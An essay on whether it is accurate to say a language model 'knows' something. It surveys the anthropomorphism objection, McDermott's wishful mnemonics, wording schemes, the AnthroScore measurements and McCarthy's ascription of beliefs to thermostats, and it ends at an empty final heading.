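# Can a Machine Know? The Anthropomorphism Objection and Who Should Define Machine Knowledge

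## The objection, the reply and the concepts behind them

Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, routinely write that a model "knows" something, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Critics accept that a current chatbot will answer "Berlin" when asked, but they object to the verb. They call it anthropomorphism, the description of something non-human in terms that properly apply to humans, and conclude that the sentence is false or at least misleading. Others reply that researchers who write such sentences have usually found out something about the system, and that they should say what it is. The dispute is decades older than ChatGPT. Between 1976 and 2026, people rejected, defended or defined such words for programs, thermostats, networked processors and language models.

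A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, that its developers train to predict the next piece of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how this works. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are strings of characters that may be words, punctuation or fragments of words (one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"). The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and a series of layers then modifies each list based on the surrounding text, so the numbers for "bat" may lose their animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The network then computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, to make the right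 token slightly more probable. The weights normally stay fixed after training. The activations are the intermediate values that the network computes from the weights and a particular input, so they change with every input. Developers usually train the model further on instructions with good answers and on human ratings of its outputs. No one has to enter "Berlin is the capital of Germany" into a table of facts, because whatever makes "Berlin" the probable answer is somewhere in the weights.

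### Meaning, method and effects

People who object to saying that a machine "knows" something often treat several complaints as one, though the complaints need quite different evidence. The literature review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) covers material relevant to all of them.

One objection is that the meaning of "know" rules out applying the word to a machine. On the strongest version, "the model knows" is the same kind of mistake as "the number seven is asleep", and no experiment could help. Most critics make a weaker claim, that knowing requires something further, such as belief or a grasp of what words refer to, and that language models lack it. Goddu and colleagues, whom Freire and colleagues cite, write that language models "don't know anything" in the human sense, because they generate language without a grounded grasp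 of meaning or truth. To assess this claim, we need to say what knowing requires and then investigate whether the system has it. Until we have said what knowing requires, correct answers about capitals cannot settle the question, however many the model gives.

How competent speakers use the word "know" is some evidence of what it means. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people, of whom about half considered themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists disagreed that non-human entities can know things. This is evidence against reserving the word for humans, though the question was deliberately ambiguous and respondents may have been thinking of dogs. Asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% yes, while 31% of the computer scientists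 said no and 34% yes. Asked whether language models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The groups are small (roughly 53 and 38 people), and a vote doesn't establish what knowledge is. Still, most of the resistance seems to concern language models in particular rather than the general idea of a non-human knower.

People often support the objection about meaning by saying that a language model "only" predicts the next token. Keller and Eisenmann think this is a mistake, because a simple training objective does not imply simple internal processing. They compare training to evolution, which produced territorial defence and social bonds even though its primary objectives are simply survival and reproduction. The comparison answers a bad argument against machine knowledge, but it is not a good argument for machine knowledge, since complicated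 processing alone does not amount to knowledge.

The methodological objection is that using the word "know" assumes what the researcher should be showing. Freire and colleagues note that even experts make this mistake. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Germany, gets "Berlin" back and writes that the model knows the capital. The researcher observed only one output, but a reader will take the sentence to mean more, for instance that the model would also answer correctly if the question were worded differently. Supporting that broader claim requires a further test that the model could fail.

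Keller and Eisenmann recount a related dispute that shows what such a test looks like. Psychologists use stories to test whether children can track other people's beliefs. In one, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the child must say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, passed tests of this kind. When Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that the person in the story could see the popcorn, the model often still answered as if the person were deceived. Pi and colleagues (2025) then found that many such errors disappeared once the story stated what a person can see through a transparent bag. They attributed these errors to a gap in the model's information about the physical world, not a failure to represent beliefs. That may not settle the dispute, but researchers could make progress on it only because someone varied the task instead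 of simply crediting the model with an understanding of belief.

The last complaint is that the word misleads readers and users, whatever its author meant by it. Psychologists can test this. In a preregistered study that Freire and colleagues describe, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were also more likely to take its advice. Participants who credited it with emotions and feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. So the attribution of knowledge may matter more here than the attribution of an inner life, which gets most of the attention. But the finding is a correlation, and people may credit ChatGPT with knowledge because they already rely on it. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave showed that people who could consult a faulty AI assistant did worse on reasoning problems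 than people without one, and that consulting it raised their confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. They did not vary how the assistant was described. The direct test would be to randomly assign readers to see the same results described either with "the model knows" or with a drier wording, and to measure how far each group then trusts the system.

Answering one of these complaints does not answer the others. It might be true, in some good sense, that a model knows the capital of Germany, and saying so might still lead a reader to trust the same model on drug dosages. The statement might also be strictly false but harmless, because everyone in the laboratory understands it as shorthand.

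### The reply

The weak form of the reply is that everybody talks this way. The strong form is that researchers publish claims about machine knowledge, which other people are supposed to check. Fierro and colleagues quote papers on the "knowledge contained in language models", on their "knowledge gaps" and on how they "encode knowledge". Without a definition of knowledge, two readers could agree about every output a model has produced and still disagree about whether it knows the capital of Germany. Whoever publishes such a claim should therefore define the term. The objection that the ordinary word belongs to people is a reason to define it for machines, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to define.

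Replacing "knows" with "encodes" or "represents" does not solve the problem. These verbs sound more technical, but they are just as unclear unless authors say which of two things they mean. In the weaker sense, a model represents information if an outside observer can read it off the activations, typically with a small classifier called a probe. Freire and colleagues point out that information can be readable in this way without the model using it robustly or causally. In the stronger sense, the model's behaviour must depend on the information. Li and colleagues, in a study that the review cites, trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the network's behaviour changed, which supports the stronger reading for Othello boards.

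The reply answers the complaint about method fairly well, because an explicit definition specifies which test to run. It answers the complaint about meaning only if there is some justification for using the old word for what has been defined. It may not answer the complaint about effects at all, since people who never read the definition will still understand the word in its ordinary sense.

An author can also avoid the word "knows" or use it loosely. Avoiding it is a respectable choice as long as the author does not make the same claim with another verb. Freire and colleagues suggest writing that a system's output "contains that answer", which is accurate but claims less than most researchers want to, because it covers one output and they are interested in many more. Fierro and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues chose to study the "beliefs" of language models because knowledge is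 harder to establish. But belief is a mental word too, so the critic will repeat the objection. An author uses "knows" loosely when a plain description of the results could replace every occurrence with nothing lost. Freire and colleagues accept such mentalistic shorthand if its scope is explicit. Loose use becomes a problem when the paper's conclusion depends on the word but the results support only the plain description. An author who defines the word has more to do, because they must state conditions and show that the system meets them.

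### What philosophers ask of a knower

Philosophers have long tried to state such conditions for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* discusses knowing *that* something is so, for example that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The words after "that" state a proposition, which can be true or false. Knowing *how* to ride a bicycle seems to be an ability and not a relation to a truth, although philosophers argue about how far the two can be separated. The distinction matters for machines because an experiment may demonstrate an ability, such as producing correct sentences about capitals, and its author may then report it as knowledge that something is so.

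On the traditional analysis, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person has justification for believing it. The truth condition makes "know" a factive verb. Someone can believe that Hamburg is the capital of Germany but cannot know it, because it is false. Belief here means being sure or committed, not just finding something probable. The justification condition excludes luck. If William flips a coin, becomes convinced for no reason that it will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he did not know that it would.

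Not everyone thinks that every use of "know" requires all of this. Hawthorne (2002) asks how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and one natural answer is the number who say "Vienna", whatever their reasons. If "know" has such a lightweight sense, the sentence about Berlin looks much less extravagant. Even this sense requires a true belief, though. We take the belief for granted when a student gives the answer, but whether a language model's answer expresses a belief is part of the dispute. Radford (1966) went further and doubted that knowledge requires belief. In his example, Albert thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right because he once learned them. Radford held that Albert knows the answers without believing them. Critics say either that Albert has a tacit belief or that he does not know.

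The traditional analysis has a more famous problem. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) described two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. He has good reasons for his belief, but it is true because of his own coins, which he has never counted. Gettier concluded that Smith does not know, and that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. Most epistemologists agree. They have since proposed many additional conditions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the resulting analyses has won wide acceptance.

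A language model could be right by luck, much as Smith was. Suppose a model names Berlin as Germany's capital only because its training text mentions Berlin more than any other German city. The answer is right, but the same method might produce "Sydney" for Australia, whose capital is Canberra. Someone who checked only the answer about Germany would not notice this flaw.

Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs, even if the believer cannot give reasons for it. Dretske wanted an account of knowledge on which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things without performing the intellectual operations that traditional analyses seem to require, and he asked what an animal with reliable beliefs would gain from a further justification for them. This position is attractive to anyone who hopes to apply the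 word "know" to machines, because researchers can measure reliability. But it presupposes that there is a belief to assess, and it leaves open which process to count, which epistemologists call the generality problem. Naming a country's most-mentioned city gives the right capital for Germany, France and Austria but the wrong one for Australia, Turkey and Brazil, so the reliability of this process depends on which questions the tester includes. Reliability also does not remove the difficulty about luck. Someone who drives through a county full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one forms a true belief through good eyesight, but most philosophers would deny that he knows there is a barn in front of him.

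### Replacing a concept instead of analysing it

If no analysis of human knowledge is generally accepted, it is unreasonable to demand that computer scientists produce the correct one before they publish anything. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a different task, explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one for a stated purpose. For example, people once counted whales as fish because whales live in water. Zoologists introduced a narrower concept that excludes whales because it let them make far more generalizations about the animals that remained.

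Carnap judged an explication by four criteria, not by whether it was true or false. It should be *similar* to the old concept, so that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed. It should be *exact*, with explicit rules for its use. It should be *fruitful*, which for Carnap meant that it supports many general statements. And it should be as *simple* as the other three criteria permit. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that this procedure changes the subject, because giving someone a new concept does not resolve their puzzle about the everyday one. A critic of machine knowledge can make the same objection, and it has some force when an author defines "know" in a thin technical way and then tells newspapers that machines know things.

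The criteria at least let us say what is wrong with a bad definition. Suppose someone proposes that a model knows a fact whenever it completes one particular sentence correctly. This definition is exact and simple, but it would count a lucky guess as knowledge, so it matches the old concept poorly. It would also not be very fruitful, because we could not use the fact that a model "knows" the capital of Germany in this sense to predict its answer when the question is worded differently.

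## McDermott's program named UNDERSTAND and later rules on wording

Long before language models, the artificial intelligence researcher Drew McDermott complained that researchers in his own field used words like "knows" to assume what they should be showing. He begins his six-page newsletter article, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), by admitting that AI has always been close to crackpottery. According to Ireson-Paine's later commentary of the same title, McDermott ridicules three mistakes, including the use of "wishful mnemonics", and confesses to making them himself.

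A mnemonic is a name that a programmer gives to part of a program as a reminder of what the part is for. The computer runs the program the same way whatever the name is. A mnemonic is wishful when it describes what the programmer hopes the part will do. McDermott imagines a researcher who gives the name UNDERSTAND to the main loop of his program, the block of instructions that it repeats as it runs. Someone who reads the code may then believe that the program understands things, though the only evidence for this is the name. McDermott writes that this researcher is, "until proven innocent", merely begging the question, and that he misleads himself most.

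McDermott's remedy is to call the loop G0034 and then try to convince oneself, or anyone else, that it implements some part of understanding. G0034 is a gensym, a kind of arbitrary symbol that the programming language Lisp can generate automatically.

Renaming a routine tests whether its behavior justifies its original name. It doesn't test readability, since scrambling the names makes any program harder to read. If we rename a routine called SORT and feed it lists of numbers, every list comes back in order, and a person who never saw the original name would soon suggest "sort". If we rename UNDERSTAND, anyone who wants the old name back has to describe what the loop does with its input. The description might be "compares each sentence with forty stored patterns", which may be useful, but few people would call it understanding.

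### Happiness as G1073

McDermott's other example is about semantic networks, which AI programs of the time often used to store facts as labelled nodes joined by labelled links. To record that happiness is a state of mind, a programmer would join the node HAPPINESS to the node STATE-OF-MIND with a link called IS-A. The essay *Truly Part of You*, which retells the example, writes this as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). McDermott renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 and says the result, IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), "looks much more dubious".

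The program can still do everything it could before, because it has the same two nodes and the same link. But the new label no longer prompts readers to add their own knowledge about states of mind, as the English one did. The essay takes the renaming further, to G1071(G1072, G1073), and now nobody can tell whether the entry is about happiness, apples or hamburgers. The link's name can mislead as much as the nodes' names, and Ireson-Paine reports that McDermott spends three pages on the abuse of IS-A alone.

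*Truly Part of You* adds a different test, which asks whether a system could produce a piece of knowledge again after it was deleted. A program that only stores the record "seven plus six is thirteen" could not recover it unless a person typed it in again, while a program that can add would get it back at once. Unlike renaming, which exposes a description supported only by its wording, deletion shows whether a stored item is connected to anything else in the system. A critic could reasonably demand that connection even of a program whose labels are all harmless.

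### What would prove the programmer innocent

McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" leaves open the possibility that a program could understand something. He puts the burden of proof on the person who uses the word, so a researcher who shows that G0034 implements some part of understanding may use the word again. Ireson-Paine's paraphrase is stronger, since it adds that the program will never understand language, or at least not in the way a human does. That may be true, but it is a prediction about machines, and renaming a program cannot establish it. Renaming removes one bad reason for saying that a program understands, but does not settle whether there are good ones.

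McDermott's standard of proof is also rather loose. The researcher has to convince himself or someone else, and people can be easy to convince. ELIZA was an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. As Freire and colleagues recount, its users credited it with understanding and empathy on the strength of fairly superficial cues in its replies. They were reacting to the conversation, so renaming every part of the program would not have helped them. Somebody therefore has to say beforehand what G0034 must do to earn the name. (John McCarthy, another AI researcher of the period, thought that usefulness could justify such words and was willing to apply them even to thermostats.)

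### Learning, and tests named after skills

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she describes their lure as one of several fallacies. Her main example is "learning". She argues that if a machine had learned something in the human sense, we would expect it to be able to apply what it learned in different contexts. Yet researchers in the subfield of transfer learning were still working out how to get machines to do this.

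This is a good use of McDermott's standard because it specifies what a program would have to do to justify the word, so the verdict can change. Developers had typically trained a separate model for each task, such as translation, but Keller and Eisenmann write that models trained on large amounts of text surprisingly generalized to a vast range of tasks. By Mitchell's criterion, "learning" is therefore a less wishful word for a current language model than for most of its predecessors, though the failures with the transparent bag show gaps in this generalization.

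Mitchell also points out that researchers name benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, after the skills they hope to measure. GLUE, for example, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Keller and Eisenmann report that models came close to 100% on GLUE and a similar test much sooner than expected, starting with BERT, an early predecessor of today's systems. If the name had been accurate, computers would have nearly mastered understanding English. Researchers instead built harder benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, and newer models soon did very well on those too. It would have been more accurate to say from the start that BERT did well on a particular set of questions, and then to argue about what else someone who can answer them should be able to do.

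### Three grades of wording

Unlike Mitchell, who criticizes a habit, Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) offer authors a scheme for checking their own sentences. Their paper, *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, responds to Blake Lemoine, who had worked with Google's dialogue model LaMDA and suggested that it might be sentient. They saw his suggestion as part of a wider tendency in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such systems.

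Their scheme has three grades. *Non-anthropomorphic* wording correctly describes how a model functions without implying human capabilities, as in "The decoder generates the next token in a sequence." *Ambiguous* wording is also correct, but a non-expert could read a human capability into it, as in "The model produces a summary." *Explicit* anthropomorphism unambiguously and wrongly implies a human capability, as in "The model writes a brand new article by itself." They want researchers to avoid explicit anthropomorphism, but they allow ambiguous wording if the author explains it well enough to prevent misunderstanding.

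The advice is sensible for many sentences. Shardlow and Przybyła point out that when an author writes that a model "uses" a technique to improve its results, the researcher applied the technique, so the usual wording hides who did the work. The scheme is less helpful for deciding whether a model knows anything, because the definition of the explicit grade contains the word "erroneously". An author must already have shown that the model does not know that Berlin is the capital of Germany before putting "the model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany" in that grade. An author who assigned the grade because of the verb alone would beg the question as McDermott's programmer did, but against the machine instead of in its favor.

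In assessing phrases such as "the model knows", Shardlow and Przybyła write that a model has no inherent knowledge beyond an internal structured representation of patterns in the vocabulary it has encountered. Their example is the question of which city has the oldest train station in the world. A language model may continue with "Manchester", which they say is correct. On their account, though, the model does not know what a train station is or remember any facts; its training text contained "oldest", "train station" and "Manchester" close together many times.

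If that is all that happens, the verdict is reasonable, since the model is right about Manchester only by luck. To find out, a researcher would have to ask about the second-oldest station or add a false claim about Liverpool to the question. The phrase "patterns of vocabulary" is also broad. Shardlow and Przybyła themselves explain that words with similar meanings, such as "pine" and "spruce", occur in similar contexts, so a program can represent something about their meaning by tracking which words appear near them. Patterns of vocabulary therefore carry information about more than vocabulary, and the Othello network from the previous section suggests that a model can use that information.

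Most of *Deanthropomorphising NLP* argues that language models cannot be conscious. The argument relies on integrated information theory, according to which a system is conscious only if its parts affect one another in a sufficiently unified way. A network in which information flows only from input to output does not meet this condition. Even if we accept the theory, the argument doesn't establish whether a model knows anything, because consciousness is not one of the traditional conditions on knowledge. Someone could connect the two by claiming that belief requires consciousness, but they would need to argue for that separately.

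Strict avoidance of anthropomorphism also has critics. Keller and Eisenmann think prominent arguments against anthropomorphism rest on two misconceptions, one about optimization processes and one about cognitive capacity. They deny that a simple training objective implies simple processing, and they want a discussion that takes the differences between humans and models seriously without ruling out machine cognition in advance. This is a fair reply to the claim that a model cannot know because it merely follows instructions. McDermott could accept it without changing his advice, since he wanted evidence to justify the word and never said such evidence could not exist.

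*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, raises a problem for people who would rather define a word than avoid it. Lipton and Steinhardt call it a "suggestive definition" when researchers give a technical meaning to a term that already has a colloquial one, which brings in the old connotations without any argument for them. Their examples include "reading comprehension" for a task, "curiosity" and "fear" for techniques, and "thought vectors" for a component. They do not want to ban all such language, because it can acknowledge a source of inspiration if properly qualified. But they worry that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later writers will confuse some readers whether they keep the term or replace it.

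Even a good, exact definition of machine knowledge would be open to this objection. The person who writes the definition knows its limits, but another laboratory may cite it when reporting how much its model "knows" and leave those limits out. The choice of word therefore matters as well as the definition, and a coined term might sometimes work better, though this isn't a decisive reason against defining the word.

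### Renaming parts that nobody named

The renaming test works on sentences in papers as well as on code. Keller and Eisenmann, summarizing a study by Kosinski (2024), write that "GPT-4 solves about as many false belief tasks as 6 year old children." The story about popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate" is one such task. If we replace the suggestive term "false belief," the sentence becomes "GPT-4 solves about as many G0034 tasks as 6 year old children."

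The sentence keeps most of its meaning, because it reports a count. We can still describe a G0034 task without mentioning beliefs: a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories with questions, so that GPT-4 could not have memorized them. But we lose the conclusion many readers draw from the score, that GPT-4 keeps track of what other people believe, because the task's original name had suggested it. To justify that conclusion, we need to know how GPT-4 does on other tasks that require the same ability.

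Keller and Eisenmann describe some of this evidence, which is mixed. Chen and colleagues (2024) built another new set of tasks, on which language models did better than chance and larger models did better than smaller ones, but GPT-4 remained about ten percentage points below humans on every task. Duijn and colleagues (2023) used a harder kind of story, in which one character has a belief about another's belief. Large models such as GPT-4 passed the original version but did not always pass reworded or altered ones. A cautious author might conclude that GPT-4 solves many stories of this type but that its success depends too much on the wording, so the description "tracks beliefs" is perhaps half justified.

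Renaming the parts of the model itself is harder, because the whole network in effect already consists of gensyms. McDermott's programmer wrote the loop and chose its name, but nobody wrote the part of a language model that produces "Berlin". Keller and Eisenmann note that it is hard to work out what any one weight is for, because training sets the weights automatically. Even the input words are converted to arbitrary numbers, so "unhappiness" becomes 359, 71 and 66291.

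This removes one of McDermott's criticisms. The entry about happiness looked like knowledge only because of its English labels. A language model would still answer "Berlin" if researchers forgot every label they had attached to its parts, so its success must come from something other than suggestive naming. A critic can reply that the same problem remains on a larger scale. If IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) represents nothing about happiness, it isn't obvious why billions of numbers standing for tokens should represent anything about Berlin.

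I think the number of connections matters here, though it does not settle the question. Nobody could work out the meaning of G1071(G1072, G1073) from that entry alone. But suppose someone replaced every word in a large library with a number, always using the same number for the same word. A codebreaker would have a decent chance of working out which number meant "Berlin", because each number would appear in thousands of sentences that limited what it could mean. With enough connections, then, a codebreaker could recover some of the deleted names, but only by drawing on what they already know about things like cities. Much of the disagreement over whether language models grasp what words refer to is about whether a system that has only the numbers could get as far.

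McDermott's other criticism, that the person who describes the system begs the question, still applies to learned networks, because researchers who study the inside of a network name its parts after training. Keller and Eisenmann report that some artificial neurons activate for specific concepts. A researcher who finds one that activates on sentences about Germany may be tempted to call it the Germany neuron. A more disciplined researcher would call it neuron 4071 and list what she observed: which sentences activate it, which similar sentences do not, and how the model's answers change when she switches it off. If the neuron turns out to respond to any mention of a European country, "Germany neuron" would have been a wishful name.

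### How common the language is

Whether such wording is common enough to worry about is something researchers can measure. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, devised an automatic method that does not need a list of forbidden words. It relies on the fact that English speakers use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things. Take the sentence "The model knows the capital of Germany." The software blanks out "the model" and uses RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill gaps, to estimate how probable each pronoun is in that position. The score of the sentence is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

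A = ln (probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun)

If RoBERTa gave pronouns such as "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.10 and "it" a probability of 0.05 (invented numbers), the ratio would be 2 and the score about 0.7. A score of 0 means that both kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a negative score means that the sentence describes the model more as a thing. A text's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

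To check the method, two of the authors marked 400 sentences as anthropomorphic or not, without seeing the scores. They agreed closely after two rounds, and the sentences they marked as anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. The average score in the randomly drawn part of the sample was −3.28, a score at which "it" is about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. So the typical sentence about a model or an algorithm is not anthropomorphic by this measure.

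Cheng and colleagues applied the method to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics and 55,000 in computational linguistics, from 2007 to 2023. Anthropomorphism rose steadily in both collections and was more common in papers about language models than in most other areas. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) counted the abstracts with at least one sentence that scored above 0. Among computer science papers that mention a system, network or model, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In computational linguistics, interpretability was one of the topics with the highest rates. Interpretability researchers look inside trained networks and name what they find, so McDermott's advice applies to them in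 particular.

These percentages depend heavily on what one counts. Shardlow and Przybyła hand-checked the first 100 abstracts from a leading computational linguistics conference in 2022. Of the 81 on language modelling, 32 (40%) used anthropomorphic terms. Ibrahim and Cheng's automatic count of the field's wider literature, which covers 2007 to 2022, reached only 11% by the final year. The samples and the standards both differ, as Shardlow and Przybyła objected even to saying that a model "addresses" a problem.

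The score also does not distinguish false attributions from true ones, or even from denials. One of the high-scoring examples that Cheng and colleagues print is a statement that large language models "don't actually think". They also found that words in a standard "cognition" category, which includes "know", were more common in the low-scoring sentences, perhaps because the category also contains ordinary academic words such as "but" and "if". The rising percentages are therefore good evidence that researchers increasingly write about their systems as they would about people. But we can learn little from them about how often researchers claim that a model knows something, and nothing about how often the claim is justified.

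### Effects on readers and on research

Cheng and colleagues also scored about 14,000 news headlines that cite research papers, and found much more anthropomorphism in them than in the abstracts. This fits the fear that shorthand that is harmless in the laboratory becomes misleading outside it. But the comparison doesn't show that a paper's wording causes a headline's wording. Style may account for part of the gap, since high-scoring sentences also tend to be shorter and more conversational, as headlines are. Ibrahim and Cheng cite studies in which seeing a system as human-like influences how much people trust it, rely on it and confide in it, and they report that this affects experts as well as novices. That perception depends on many things besides the wording of abstracts, including the system's voice and manners.

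McDermott expected the researcher to be the first person misled, and Ibrahim and Cheng describe one way this might happen. Researchers who think of a model as reasoning may assume that it should reason in words, as people seem to, and so they have it write out its steps. This has worked well, and Ibrahim and Cheng count it among the successes of anthropomorphic thinking. But Hao and colleagues (2025) tried feeding the model's final internal state back in as the next input without first turning it into a word, which has no obvious human counterpart. Researchers could stop using the word "reasoning" and still not think of trying this, because they would still assume that the steps must be in words. Ibrahim and Cheng therefore want the field to examine its assumptions as well as its vocabulary, and to pursue human-like and non-human-like methods side by side.

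## McCarthy's thermostat and the usefulness test

McDermott wanted researchers to prove that a program deserved a word like "understand", but he did not say what the proof should contain. John McCarthy, of Stanford's AI laboratory, tried to specify this for a whole family of mental words. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he asks when a customer could rightly complain that a booking program knows he wants a reservation to Boston and can give him one, but won't.

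According to McCarthy, such an ascription is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand how the machine is built, what it has done or will do, or how to repair or improve it. If the customer made his complaint about a clerk, we would learn that the clerk had received the request and could make the booking, but that something else was stopping him. The complaint about the program is legitimate if we learn the same things about the program. It is useful if, say, it leads the customer to stop retyping his request and look for the rule that blocks it.

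Neither test is quite a test of truth. The complaint could have the same meaning for the program as for the clerk and still be false, because the request never arrived. The tests can also give different results. McCarthy thinks mental words are most straightforward to apply to machines whose structure we know, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. He adds that they are perhaps never logically required, even for people.

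McCarthy also ascribes mental qualities one at a time. He says the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds", so a program might have beliefs without having beliefs about those beliefs or a sense of humor. He declines to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. If someone sets the thermostat to 68 degrees and the room cools to 66, then on his account the thermostat believes that the room is too cold and signals the furnace. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on,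 who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. He also does not claim that it understands the concept "too cold". The sentence "The room is too cold" has a structure in our language, but not in the thermostat.

McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He chose it because such a simple case shows clearly what an ascription involves, and partly to provoke people who regard talk of machine beliefs as intellectual sloppiness. He later compared the thermostat to the number one, and a stone, which has no beliefs, to zero. If we only had to count sets with one member, we would not bother with numbers, but a number system that left out one would be worse.

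Ascribing beliefs and a goal to thermostats already has a small benefit if we consider them as a class. One may contain a metal strip that bends as it warms and another an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs and the same goal describe both.

The benefit grows when something breaks. When it was once too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Each hypothesis would send the plumber to a different part of the system. In fact, neither thermostat had made a mistake. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. McCarthy also points out that the system did not *know* that it couldn't turn off the water, since nothing in it registered the failure. A better system would detect and report the failure, so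 the mental vocabulary helps describe what this one lacks.

McCarthy's most practical example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it will not run a user's job, perhaps it believes that the user doesn't want to run, has just run, or has used up his quota. The people who maintain such a system often did not write it, but they can test these hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of how it works internally.

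McCarthy agrees that a programmer with the complete text of the program could work out its behavior without mentioning beliefs. But he argues that she usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment, and that a simulation might be a billion times too slow. Thinking of a fault as a false belief also narrows her search to how the program represents that belief and what caused it. Unlike the name UNDERSTAND in McDermott's example, the description "it believes his quota is exhausted" therefore suggests a check that could show it to be wrong.

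### Two tools for defining mental words

McCarthy thought mental words seemed hard to define partly because people had used methods that were too weak. He proposed two other methods.

The first is *definition relative to an approximate theory*. A ski instructor says that a student would not have fallen if he had bent his knees. A colleague says the student fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the run and agree that the instructor was right, even though the film doesn't show a run in which the student bent his knees. According to McCarthy, they can agree because they share a theory of skiing that treats knee bend and weight distribution as separate quantities, so within the theory they can change one and leave the other as it was.

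He illustrates the same idea with numbers. Suppose u = f(x, y, z), where x, y and z are all 1, f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. Within this theory, it is true that if x were 2, u would be 5. Someone could object that in the real world, raising x to 2 would also have changed y. Whether to accept the theory is a separate question, and people who disagree about it can still agree on what follows within the theory.

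McCarthy defines a deliberate action as an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different. Suppose a booking program refuses a ticket because it is holding the last seats for regular customers. The refusal was deliberate if changing only that intention would have produced a ticket, but not if the real cause was a jammed printer. The concept may seem to disappear when we describe the machine atom by atom, because no single arrangement of atoms corresponds to "the same machine with a different intention". McCarthy accepts this, because he thinks some useful concepts have meaning only within an approximate theory and can't be made more precise than the theory allows.

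McCarthy applies his other tool, *second-order structural definition*, to belief. A table can list, for every state of a machine, the sentences it believes in that state. McCarthy writes B(s, p) for "in state s, the machine believes p". An engineer can write such a table for one machine that she understands, but he thought no single formula could do this for all machines. He therefore proposed to define what makes a table good. The statement β(W, M, B) means that B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. This definition is second-order because it applies to a way of ascribing beliefs rather than directly to the machine's states. A table is good if it ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true.

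McCarthy lists criteria for a good table:

- The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of some of the others.
- They should change in reasonable ways, for example through observation, communication or inference.
- They should be as consistent as possible.
- The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If it makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
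- Of two tables that explain its behavior equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs.

Three rivals to McCarthy's table for the thermostat show how the criteria work. The first adds a belief that Wellington won at Waterloo, which we should leave out because it explains nothing further. The second swaps the labels, so that the thermostat in a cold room believes that the room is too hot. It then turns on the heat, which is irrational if its goal is to make the room OK. The third keeps the swapped labels but changes the goal to making people uncomfortable. The thermostat's behavior is then rational again, but its beliefs are the reverse of what its sensor picks up, so they do not look much like observations. This is why McCarthy says that beliefs and goals may have to be defined together.

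Where several tables are reasonably good, McCarthy counts a machine as believing only what all of them ascribe to it. He compares the task to solving a cryptogram. We can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but we almost never find two quite different solutions unless the message is very short. A thermostat with three states is like a very short message, and more than one table fits it.

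### Good and bad anthropomorphism

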